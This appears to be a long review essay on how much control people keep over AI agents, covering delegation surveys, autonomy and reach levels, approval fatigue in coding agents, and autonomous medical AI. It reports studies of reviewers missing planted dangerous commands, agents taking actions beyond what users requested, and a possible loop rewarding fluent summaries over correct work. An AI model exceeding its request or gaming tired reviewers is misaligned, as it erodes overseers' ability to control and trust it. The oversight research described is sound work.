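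### The Human Agency Scale

Workers and experts also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues designed as a human-centred complement to SAE's driving levels:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | Agent and human form an equal partnership that outperforms either alone |
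| H4 | The agent requires human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Higher levels are not meant to be better. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter or so. The project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, reports that workers chose two levels higher than the experts on 16.4% of tasks. Financial examiners mostly chose H4 for work that experts mostly put at H1, while aerospace engineers chose H3 where experts chose H5.

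Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally want more agency than the technology requires. But they asked how much collaboration between worker and AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a poor measure of what workers want. A bookkeeper who wants to stop handling invoices might still answer "considerable" because she expects the software to make mistakes. An illustrator might answer "none" about drawings she would hate to give up.

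A follow-up question listed seven reasons why collaboration would be needed. Only one, about high-stakes decisions, mentioned what the worker would like to control. The others described the task, such as its need for physical action or specialist knowledge. The experts answered the same question about need, so the gap between the two groups may be a disagreement about what AI can do. Workers may have underrated the systems, or the experts may have underestimated what the jobs require. The experts did not agree especially well among themselves either. Their agreement on the scale was 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

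The definition of H3 also assumes that an equal partnership produces better work than the AI would alone. If the illustrator wants to share the drawing equally with an AI and accepts that the result will be worse than the AI's own, no level describes what she wants. H4 and H5 also depend on performance, since the person is involved because the AI would fail without her. As AI improves, tasks should therefore move down towards H1 even if nobody's wishes change.

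Later researchers have given the five steps other meanings. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, uses them to set how much authority the person has over the agent's decisions. Dan (2026), in *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration*, adapted the scale for 44 computing students and asked how much automation an AI "should ideally provide to support learning". These are different questions, and a student could think that an AI needs no human help to write an essay, that she should write it herself to learn, and that she would still rather not write it.

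The first question in WORKBank is the better one for learning what workers want. Workers are told to assume that the AI can do the task completely, so doubts about its competence should affect their answers less. However, "how much do you want it to do it for you" could refer to how strongly they want this or how much of the task they want the AI to do.

### How the capability ratings have aged

The experts rated the AI systems of early 2025. They put mathematicians at H5, and one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". Ratings like these should not guide decisions now.

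*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much AI has improved since the WORKBank survey. Its 130 tasks are based on duties that WORKBank's respondents wanted to delegate, such as checking a reporter's facts against several sources. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as the survey was closing in May 2025, and it scored 21.9% on the harder 65 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% on them a year later with the same supporting software. An agent gets credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step passes, so 45.9% understates how much of the work was right.

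Since the survey, many tasks have presumably moved from the R&D Opportunity zone to the Green Light zone, and others from Low Priority to Red Light. When a task moves to Red Light, keeping a person in charge of it becomes a choice rather than a technical necessity.

### Preferences across everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and gave every respondent one at random from each area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). This wording avoids the ambiguity in WORKBank's question.

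| Area of life | One of the five scenarios | Mean (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding a recipe | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication | 1.95 |
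| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

The order looks sensible, but people disagreed a lot within each area. For mental health, 31.8% of answers were "none" and 10.0% were "the entire amount". Personal finance had the second-highest share of "none" and the third-highest share of "the entire amount", so its middling average describes few people well.

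Communication, which ranks near the top, includes translation, customer service and appointments with providers as well as drafting messages. It covers both kinds of task, so its rank need not conflict with the example of the woman who books her flight through an assistant but writes to her grieving friend herself. Scenarios averaged fewer than 60 answers each, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare single tasks with confidence.

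### Trust and the fear of losing something worthwhile

Wheeler and colleagues tested which factors predicted a wish to delegate, using a regression that accounted for each person answering nine times. Trust was by far the strongest predictor (b = 0.473). With the other factors held constant, someone who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead (b = 0.200), had already used AI for the task (b = 0.164) or expected to save money (b = 0.074). Concern about privacy made no detectable difference.

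People wanted less automation if they feared that it would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling (b = −0.077). The effect is small. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowers the preferred amount of automation by about 0.3 points, while going from no trust to complete trust raises it by about 1.9. But the figure for trust may be inflated, because respondents rated their trust and their preferred amount of automation in the same sitting, and saying that you trust an AI with a task may partly be another way of saying that you'd let it do the task.

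The fear of lost fulfilment matters more than its size suggests because better technology won't remove it. A more reliable AI should earn more trust, but someone who enjoys writing stories still misses out on that enjoyment when the AI writes them, even if it writes them well. Formosa drew the same distinction between means that people are happy to offload and activities that are part of what they value.

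At work, the tasks people want to keep may be the ones most exposed to AI, so the common expectation that AI will take over the drudgery may be too optimistic. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers about 171 tasks and used patents to estimate each task's exposure. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and in-person contact.

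### Handing over work while staying involved

On a single scale such as Sheridan and Verplank's, handing over more of a task means being less involved in it. Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between person and AI each task would need, so their data can be used to test this.

People who gave higher ratings for collaboration did not want the AI to do clearly less, as they should have if collaborating with the AI and handing work over to it were opposite ends of one scale. The coefficient was 0.012 (p = .554), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.028 to 0.051. A null result can mean that a study was too small to find anything, but this interval is narrow. Even at its lower end, going from "no collaboration" to "essential collaboration" would reduce the amount handed over by only about 0.1 on the 0-to-4 scale.

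A single scale cannot properly show both how much work a person hands to an AI and how closely they collaborate with it. One traveller might have the AI search for, compare and book every part of a trip while she answers its questions about hotels and layovers, so she hands over nearly all the work but stays closely involved. Another might plan the whole trip himself and ask the AI only for a packing list, which involves hardly any collaboration.

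The evidence is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. The collaboration question was about what would be "needed for successful completion", so, like the Human Agency Scale, it may not measure how involved people wanted to be. The regression also controls for trust and the wish for AI leadership. People who think an AI needs a lot of help probably trust it less, so controlling for trust could hide a negative link with collaboration.

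Mental health had the highest average rating for collaboration (3.54 out of 5) and the lowest for delegation, as expected if the two are opposite ends of a single line. Learning fits this pattern less well, because it came third for delegation despite a fairly high average for collaboration, about 3.37.

### Keeping the final step

The open answers give more direct support. Anyone who wanted the AI to do at least a little could describe how it should do so, and a researcher sorted 2,156 usable answers. People asked for help or guidance in 66.2% of them, for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result in 48.0%, and for both in 25.6%.

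Some respondents said exactly at which point in a task they wanted to step in. One would let the AI find and coordinate appointment times, but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to handle changes to health routines autonomously, but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Both required approval for the step that commits them to something and left the rest to the AI.

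Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and say that participants often favoured it. That is a generous reading, since people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. The true share could well be higher, because the survey didn't ask directly about approval, some respondents may have taken it for granted, and those who wanted no automation at all never saw the question that produced these answers. When Zepf and colleagues listed approval as an option, drivers chose it about twice as often as a veto. Asking people who should have the final say on each task would measure this preference better than counting how many mention it.

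### What people do, and how experience changes it

What people say they want may not match what they do. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's website Claude.ai from April and May 2026. An automated tool rated 72% of them H4, defined in this version as the person leading and the AI assisting, and 18.2% H1 or H2. People left the most to the AI when making slide presentations, where 58.7% of conversations were at H1 or H2, compared with 4.9% for personal medical guidance. Within nearly every kind of task, conversations covered the whole scale. This fits the WORKBank ratings, which also depended little on the task.

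These results don't establish that people like to lead and do so when they can, because a chat window makes the person type each request, and the sample left out the products in which Anthropic's agents work alone for longer. The labels also may not be very reliable. The researchers compared the tool's labels with their own on ten conversations for each measure, found 56% agreement, and revised the instructions until the two matched on the same sample.

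How much control people want also changes as they use a tool. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may trust it more, or they may just have grown tired of clicking "approve".

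*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites longitudinal research in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a few visible errors can make people lose more trust in a system than the errors warrant, even when it performs better than they do.

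People who have never let an agent manage their money can only guess how they would feel about it. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents rated imaginary agents, so they had not seen those agents make mistakes. Their answers about price show how imprecise such guesses can be. The median respondent would pay $10 for a one-off service, while at least one entered $200,000.

### What preferences can justify

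Both samples probably lean towards people who are comfortable with AI. Wheeler and colleagues accepted only people who had used AI, and 61.9% of their respondents had a positive attitude to it. Half of US adults in a 2025 Pew survey that they cite were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Shao and colleagues recruited mainly through online work platforms and LinkedIn, and their respondents were younger than the workforce as a whole. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their real views out of fear for their jobs. The general public would probably hand over less to AI than these averages suggest.

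With better samples, surveys like these could reasonably set the defaults for tasks that mainly concern the user. By default, an assistant might agree to book travel but decline to write in someone's journal. Users should be able to change both settings, because a fixed one would suit neither the 31.8% who wanted no AI in mental health tasks nor the 10.0% who wanted it to do everything.

Defaults are harder to justify at work, where somebody else usually chooses the system. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference studies mostly cover what workers want AI to do, while workers have to operate within the authority and accountability structures that come with a deployed system. Payroll clerks, for example, were very willing to hand over correcting past pay errors (4.60 out of 5). They may have hoped to spend the time on something better, but their employer could hire fewer clerks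 instead. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a way to enhance workers, not replace them, because it tests duties that workers want to delegate, but an agent that does those duties well could be used for either purpose.

Surveys of users also leave out the other people a task affects. In one of Wheeler and colleagues' scenarios, respondents imagined reviewing job applicants, but the survey did not cover the applicants' views. With other factors held constant, respondents were about as willing to delegate tasks that influence the well-being of people they care about as tasks that don't (b = −0.019, p = .388), so they did not seem to hold back for other people's sake. A recruiter may have good reasons for wanting an AI to sort CVs, but we can't infer from her preference how much human attention the applicants are owed.

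## Software agents and the choice between approving, vetoing and watching

Wheeler and colleagues' respondents had to imagine the agents they rated. Many programmers use an agent every day, and the companies that supply it can record what they click. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface. Coding is therefore a good place to compare the control people say they want with the control they use.

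A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and changing code. It works through a task step by step until it finishes, gets stuck or stops for human input.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels, according to the role they leave to the user. Suppose a developer at an online shop learns that the checkout sometimes charges customers twice, and asks an agent for help. The same agent, with the same tools, could work at any of the five levels.

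| Level | User's role | How the bug gets fixed | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She looks for the cause herself and asks the agent to explain a function or suggest a few lines | She starts or approves each of the agent's actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together, and the agent writes a test that reproduces the double charge while she rewrites the payment code | She can edit the agent's work or take over at any point |
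| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks her whether the shop should refund customers automatically or have staff check each case | She can give detailed feedback and request changes, though she may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent fixes the bug and stops only if it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as updating the live shop | She approves or rejects those steps, and can set which ones need approval |
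| 5 | Observer | The agent fixes the bug, updates the live shop and keeps a log | She can read the log and shut the agent down |

The name "approver" is a little misleading, because an operator approves more actions. An operator's agent acts only when she asks or agrees, while an approver sees only the steps that she or the agent has marked as consequential. No level centres on a veto. An observer can only switch the agent off, so she cannot cancel one change and let the agent carry on.

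Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop an approver from agreeing to everything without thinking, and how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential step. For example, a command that deletes duplicate payment records may look to the agent like routine tidying. The roles are also hard to use in a questionnaire. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a draft survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, but the developers who tested it found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

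### What the agent can reach

Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from what its tools let it do. They call the second property "agency", but "reach" is clearer here because agency is also part of human autonomy. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little reach. One that can browse the web, run code and write documents has much more reach, but it has little autonomy if it asks before every step. This separation makes autonomy a choice, so a more capable model doesn't have to get more freedom.

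The test they propose for measuring autonomy partly undoes this separation. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then add increasing human help until the agent reached a target score. The least help it needed to reach that score would set its level. An agent that never consults anyone but fails half its tasks would not count as level 5 on this test, even though its user has no say in what it does.

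Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, grade reach as well, also in five levels:

- At level 1, the agent works only with the text someone gives it.
- At level 2, it can use safe local tools.
- At level 3, it can read outside sources but not change them.
- At level 4, it can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
- At level 5, it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

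An action such as deleting a database is just as hard to undo when a developer has approved it.

Safin and Balta argue that an agent should have less reach the more it does without people, because they have fewer chances to correct it. A powerful agent can be acceptable if a person triggers each operation. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock can also be acceptable if it cannot alter any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself offers the largest savings and is the hardest to justify. They illustrate this trade-off with a set of sketched curves that are not based on data.

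Two of their six design tactics put a person back into the process. A checkpoint always pauses the agent at a fixed step, such as the update to the live shop, while escalation pauses it only when it judges that it cannot safely continue. Two others limit the damage without needing anyone's attention. With tool fencing, the payment tool would reject any refund above £100, whatever amount the model entered. With write staging, the agent's changes go into a draft, and the real records don't change until someone promotes the draft. The remaining two tactics are adding or removing tools, and passing a subtask to another agent, which takes a person out of that step.

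Safin and Balta describe a public body that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers first considered having an expert confirm every email, but dropped that checkpoint as the sorting became more accurate. The agent now refers only doubtful documents to an expert. Safin and Balta count these emails as reversible because the people who receive them can catch a mistake. Anthropic, however, gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both can be right, because colleagues can return a misdirected document, but the sender can't take back what a customer has already read.

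### Where Microsoft developers draw the line

For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 developers at Microsoft to describe in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models from different companies then used fixed rules to judge from each answer the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would accept, and the majority judgment was final. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their judgments closely matched the models' majority judgments.

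The levels differ from Feng's. They resemble those in the survey about cars, but the numbering starts at 1. The five levels are no AI, AI suggestions, human approval, human veto and almost no human involvement.

Across 1,535 responses about particular tasks, the median was level 3, and 74% were at level 3 or below. That figure slightly overstates the preference for human control, because Choudhuri and colleagues assigned the lower level to the roughly 8% of responses that fell between two levels. 10% of responses were at level 4 and 16% at level 5. Developers who would give up approval seem to have little interest in a veto, although some may have left it out because they took it for granted.

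The median was level 2 for design and planning, and also for work such as mentoring and communication. Developers accepted more autonomy in testing and security than in coding.

Choudhuri and colleagues then looked at two boundaries. A developer crosses the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, when she lets the AI produce the work instead of just advising on it. She crosses the decision boundary, between levels 3 and 4, when her approval stops being necessary. These are the odds ratios for three of the ways in which developers rated a task, with 95% confidence intervals:

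| Developer's rating of the task | Crossing the action boundary | Crossing the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Feels accountable for the result | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
| Identifies with the task | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Finds it demanding | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.42) |

Each ratio is the factor by which the odds change when the rating rises by one standard deviation. A developer with a 26% chance of letting the AI decide without her approval has odds of 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35. If she rates her identification with the task one standard deviation higher, the odds fall to 0.35 × 0.78 = 0.27, a chance of about 22%. If she instead rates the task one standard deviation more demanding, the chance rises to about 30%.

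Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs whether the AI may act, while identity and demand govern whether it may decide. One developer explained her caution about code review by saying that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But the evidence for this division is weak for accountability and identity. Accountability has a statistically significant effect at only one of the two boundaries, but the intervals for its effects at each boundary overlap almost completely, so it could easily matter equally at both. The same is true of identity. The evidence is stronger for demand, because its two estimates differ in direction and their intervals barely overlap.

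An overworked developer may therefore give up her power to approve the AI's work on the difficult tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. That would be delegation in Floridi and Cowls's sense if she expected the AI to do the work well, but less clearly if she had no time to check it.

### How much depends on the developer

The most useful numbers in the Microsoft study for anyone setting a default may be two measures of how well the statistical model fits. The marginal R² was 0.07 and the conditional R² was 0.49. One can divide the variation in accepted autonomy into a part that the measured factors predict (F), a part due to other lasting differences between developers (P) and a remainder (E):

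marginal R² = F / (F + P + E) = 0.07

conditional R² = (F + P) / (F + P + E) = 0.49

The measured factors, including the kind of task and the developer's feelings about it, experience and tolerance for risk, together account for 7% of the variation in developers' answers. Other differences between individual developers account for another 42%.

If E is about 3.29, the standard assumption for models of this type, then P is 3.29 × 0.42 / 0.51, or about 2.7, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.65 on the log-odds scale. A developer who is one standard deviation more permissive than average would have about five times the average odds (e^1.65) of accepting a higher level for the same task. Identity and demand change the odds by only about a fifth.

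The 42% may be too high. Developers often described several tasks in one written answer, so a single remark about wanting to approve everything could set the level for all those tasks. But Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance, and differences between activities for 2.1%. In the survey about cars, functions and people each accounted for 20%. Functions probably mattered more there because car functions, such as weather reports and overtaking, differ more from each other than kinds of programming do.

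A company rule that required approval for planning but not for testing would therefore match very little of what the company's developers want. The company might still have good reasons for the rule, since customers who are charged twice because of a bug had no say in how closely the developer supervised her agent.

### What developers do when an agent asks

For most of its history, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. According to Anthropic's figures from early 2026, about 20% of new users' sessions involved no manual approval, but the share rose to more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

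Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying some attention. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). A developer who interrupts for reasons like these might still miss a dangerous command.

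Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with than a command to list files.

These habits can be compatible with what most of the Microsoft developers wanted, which was to approve the AI's work. A developer can let an agent run commands without her approval and still review the finished code before adding it to the shared program. This works for the code, but a command that deletes a folder takes effect before she reads anything.

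Wu and colleagues asked developers about approving both an agent's code and its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70%, compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving without a close look more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

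Some approval prompts give users little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

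Like the emergency operator's agreement with her alerts, an approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether people are checking. Planting a bad command is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers didn't reject the command even early in a session.

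The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. In "auto mode", which became the default for most individual and team users in August, an automated check examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the planted commands. That figure alone isn't enough to judge the check, because a check that blocked every action would score 100%.

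People who actively check an agent's work can still miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others. Neither their activity nor their confidence was a good sign of effective control.

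### Why repeated approval weakens oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short run, people who face one prompt after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They are trying to finish their own work while also tracking the agent's plan, what it has done and what its next action could cause. In the long run, they lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents.

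Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents, a danger that Bainbridge's factories did not have. If tired users approve whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary, training could favour agents that write such summaries over agents whose work would pass a careful check. Approvals could also mislead a company about what users want because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, people may keep approving out of habit or pressure to deliver.

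The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's test with planted commands supports the short-run claim about fatigue. For the claim about lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' own accounts and on research into other uses of AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They present the training loop only as a possibility.

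Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support, but Wu and colleagues' finding that better-informed developers were less careful counts against it.

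Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They point out that reading an explanation takes attention, which reviewers are already running out of, and that the explanation may be wrong. A better interface also does nothing about long shifts or an unqualified reviewer.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has shown this, that regulations currently require oversight, and that training on human preferences inherits the errors of tired humans. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish oversight, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that an automated check can spot plainly dangerous commands better than a tired person can, as Anthropic's test suggests.

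Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Agents could present related changes together, and reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could provide breaks, rotate the job and have people regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, although Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They also recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval, which is difficult when a developer supervises her own agent and wants to finish for the day.

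### When fewer approvals catch more faults

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and 4 of them are faulty. If the developer has to approve all 200, she gets tired and catches 30% of the faults:

4 × 0.30 = 1.2 faults caught

Now suppose an automated check picks out 20 actions for her, and these contain half of the faults. With so few to read, she catches 90% of the faults among them:

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 faults caught

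She makes a tenth as many decisions but stops half as many faults again, so her control is more effective. In general, checking fewer actions catches more faults when

(share of faults in the selection) × (catch rate on the selection) > (catch rate on everything)

With these catch rates, the selection has to contain more than a third of the faults. If her catch rate rose only to 50%, the selection would have to contain more than 60% of them. The numbers are invented, but a 30% catch rate is well above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

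*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which the reviewer tires, so referring too many actions to her can reduce safety. It also recommends limiting referrals, because an attacker could otherwise hide one harmful request among many harmless ones.

The calculation treats all faults as equally serious. If the developer reviews only a selection, she can't catch faults outside it, whereas reviewing everything gives her some chance of catching each one. If one of the two faults she never sees deletes the shop's payment records, catching 1.8 faults instead of 1.2 does little to make up for the loss. The selection should therefore include actions that are hard to undo, even when they are unlikely to be faulty. Fencing and staging can limit the harm from the rest.

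Fewer prompts also help only if people judge the remaining ones better, and Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that this is not guaranteed. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user requested. One group approved every action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

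The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the overreach, and they approved it. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Some participants may have liked what the agent offered to do. The rules also sorted actions by type, so they didn't identify those that went beyond the request. And 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the rules had little fatigue to relieve.

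Approving a plan also replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do use their power to reject. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, but an agent can depart from its plan. Plan approval therefore works better if the agent pauses whenever it does so. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of the developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted such a pause, compared with 34% of the others.

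In auto mode, Anthropic's automated check mostly determines which actions need a person's attention, although users can add their own prohibitions or return to manual approval. A developer who accepts the default may well be safer than one who clicks through 200 prompts, but much of that safety comes from Anthropic's judgment rather than her own control. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

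## Medical AI and the separate autonomy of doctors and patients

A doctor who uses AI usually meets the patient it affects, and the patient has her own right to accept or refuse treatment. Giving either the doctor or the patient more control does not automatically help the other. For example, a doctor can check every line of an AI's diagnosis and then decide on surgery without asking the patient what she wants. A test that no doctor checks can also give a patient information about her health that she would not otherwise have had.

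### What the doctor does in each billing class

American doctors use codes published by the American Medical Association (AMA) to bill for their work. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes and divides the third into three levels.

| Class | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
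| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without a conclusion | Uses the measure as one factor in a decision |
| Autonomous, level I | A diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation that is about to take effect | Gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it first |
| Autonomous, level III | Treatment that starts automatically | Reviews how it is going and can step in |

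Suppose software sets insulin doses on a hospital ward. At level I, the doctor must approve each new dose. At level II, the dose changes in ten minutes unless she vetoes it. At level III, the dose changes without waiting for her, and she checks a day's readings to see whether the patient's blood sugar is staying in range. In the older wording of the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), level III left it to the doctor to contest what the software did. The revision adds that she must oversee the software.

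Assistive software can have more influence than its classification suggests, like the mail program that only ranks messages. If it marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a tired radiologist may barely look at the rest of it.

None of the table's five rows gives the patient a role. This matters little for billing, but the classes have wider uses. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, 43 codes now rely on them, and precise terms help doctors understand how much oversight an algorithm needs. If a hospital took its entire policy on human control from this table, the policy would cover doctors but not patients.

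### An eye test without an eye doctor

In 2025, the AMA used retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. Diabetes can seriously damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye before people notice anything wrong, so doctors advise regular checks. In 2018, US regulators authorised a system called IDx-DR to do the check without an eye doctor.

Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph each eye twice. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough and prompts staff to retake them if not. If it detects more than mild disease, it flags the patient for referral to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in 12 months. No specialist looks at the pictures before the patient gets the result.

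Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites for *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. It detected 87.2% of the people who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the results would look like this:

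200 × 0.872 = 174 correctly referred, and 26 missed

800 × 0.093 = 74 referred unnecessarily

The specialist will discover the 74 false alarms when those patients arrive, but nobody is due to examine the other 26 patients for a year. The family doctor who ordered the test could overrule the AI, but she probably can't read retinal photographs well enough to know when to do so, so she has control in name only.

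The patient may still be better off. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to the AI test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the test. Only 22% of the second group had an eye examination within six months, so the rest did not benefit from a specialist's judgment in that time. In Prunkl's terms, the automated test added to the agency of the patients who took it, because someone who knows that her eyes are in danger can decide what to do about it.

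### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system that goes further because it can lead directly to treatment. Doctronic, an AI company, renews prescriptions there under a state programme that temporarily waives certain laws. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

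The list has 192 drugs, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also includes contraceptives, vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, changes in her health and whether she has had the blood tests she needs. It then either renews the prescription or passes her to a doctor. She pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a physician's website.

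The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Later accounts differ on the details. Deseret News (2026) gives a much higher threshold for leaving the first phase, 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the share of cases checked in the second phase at only 10%.

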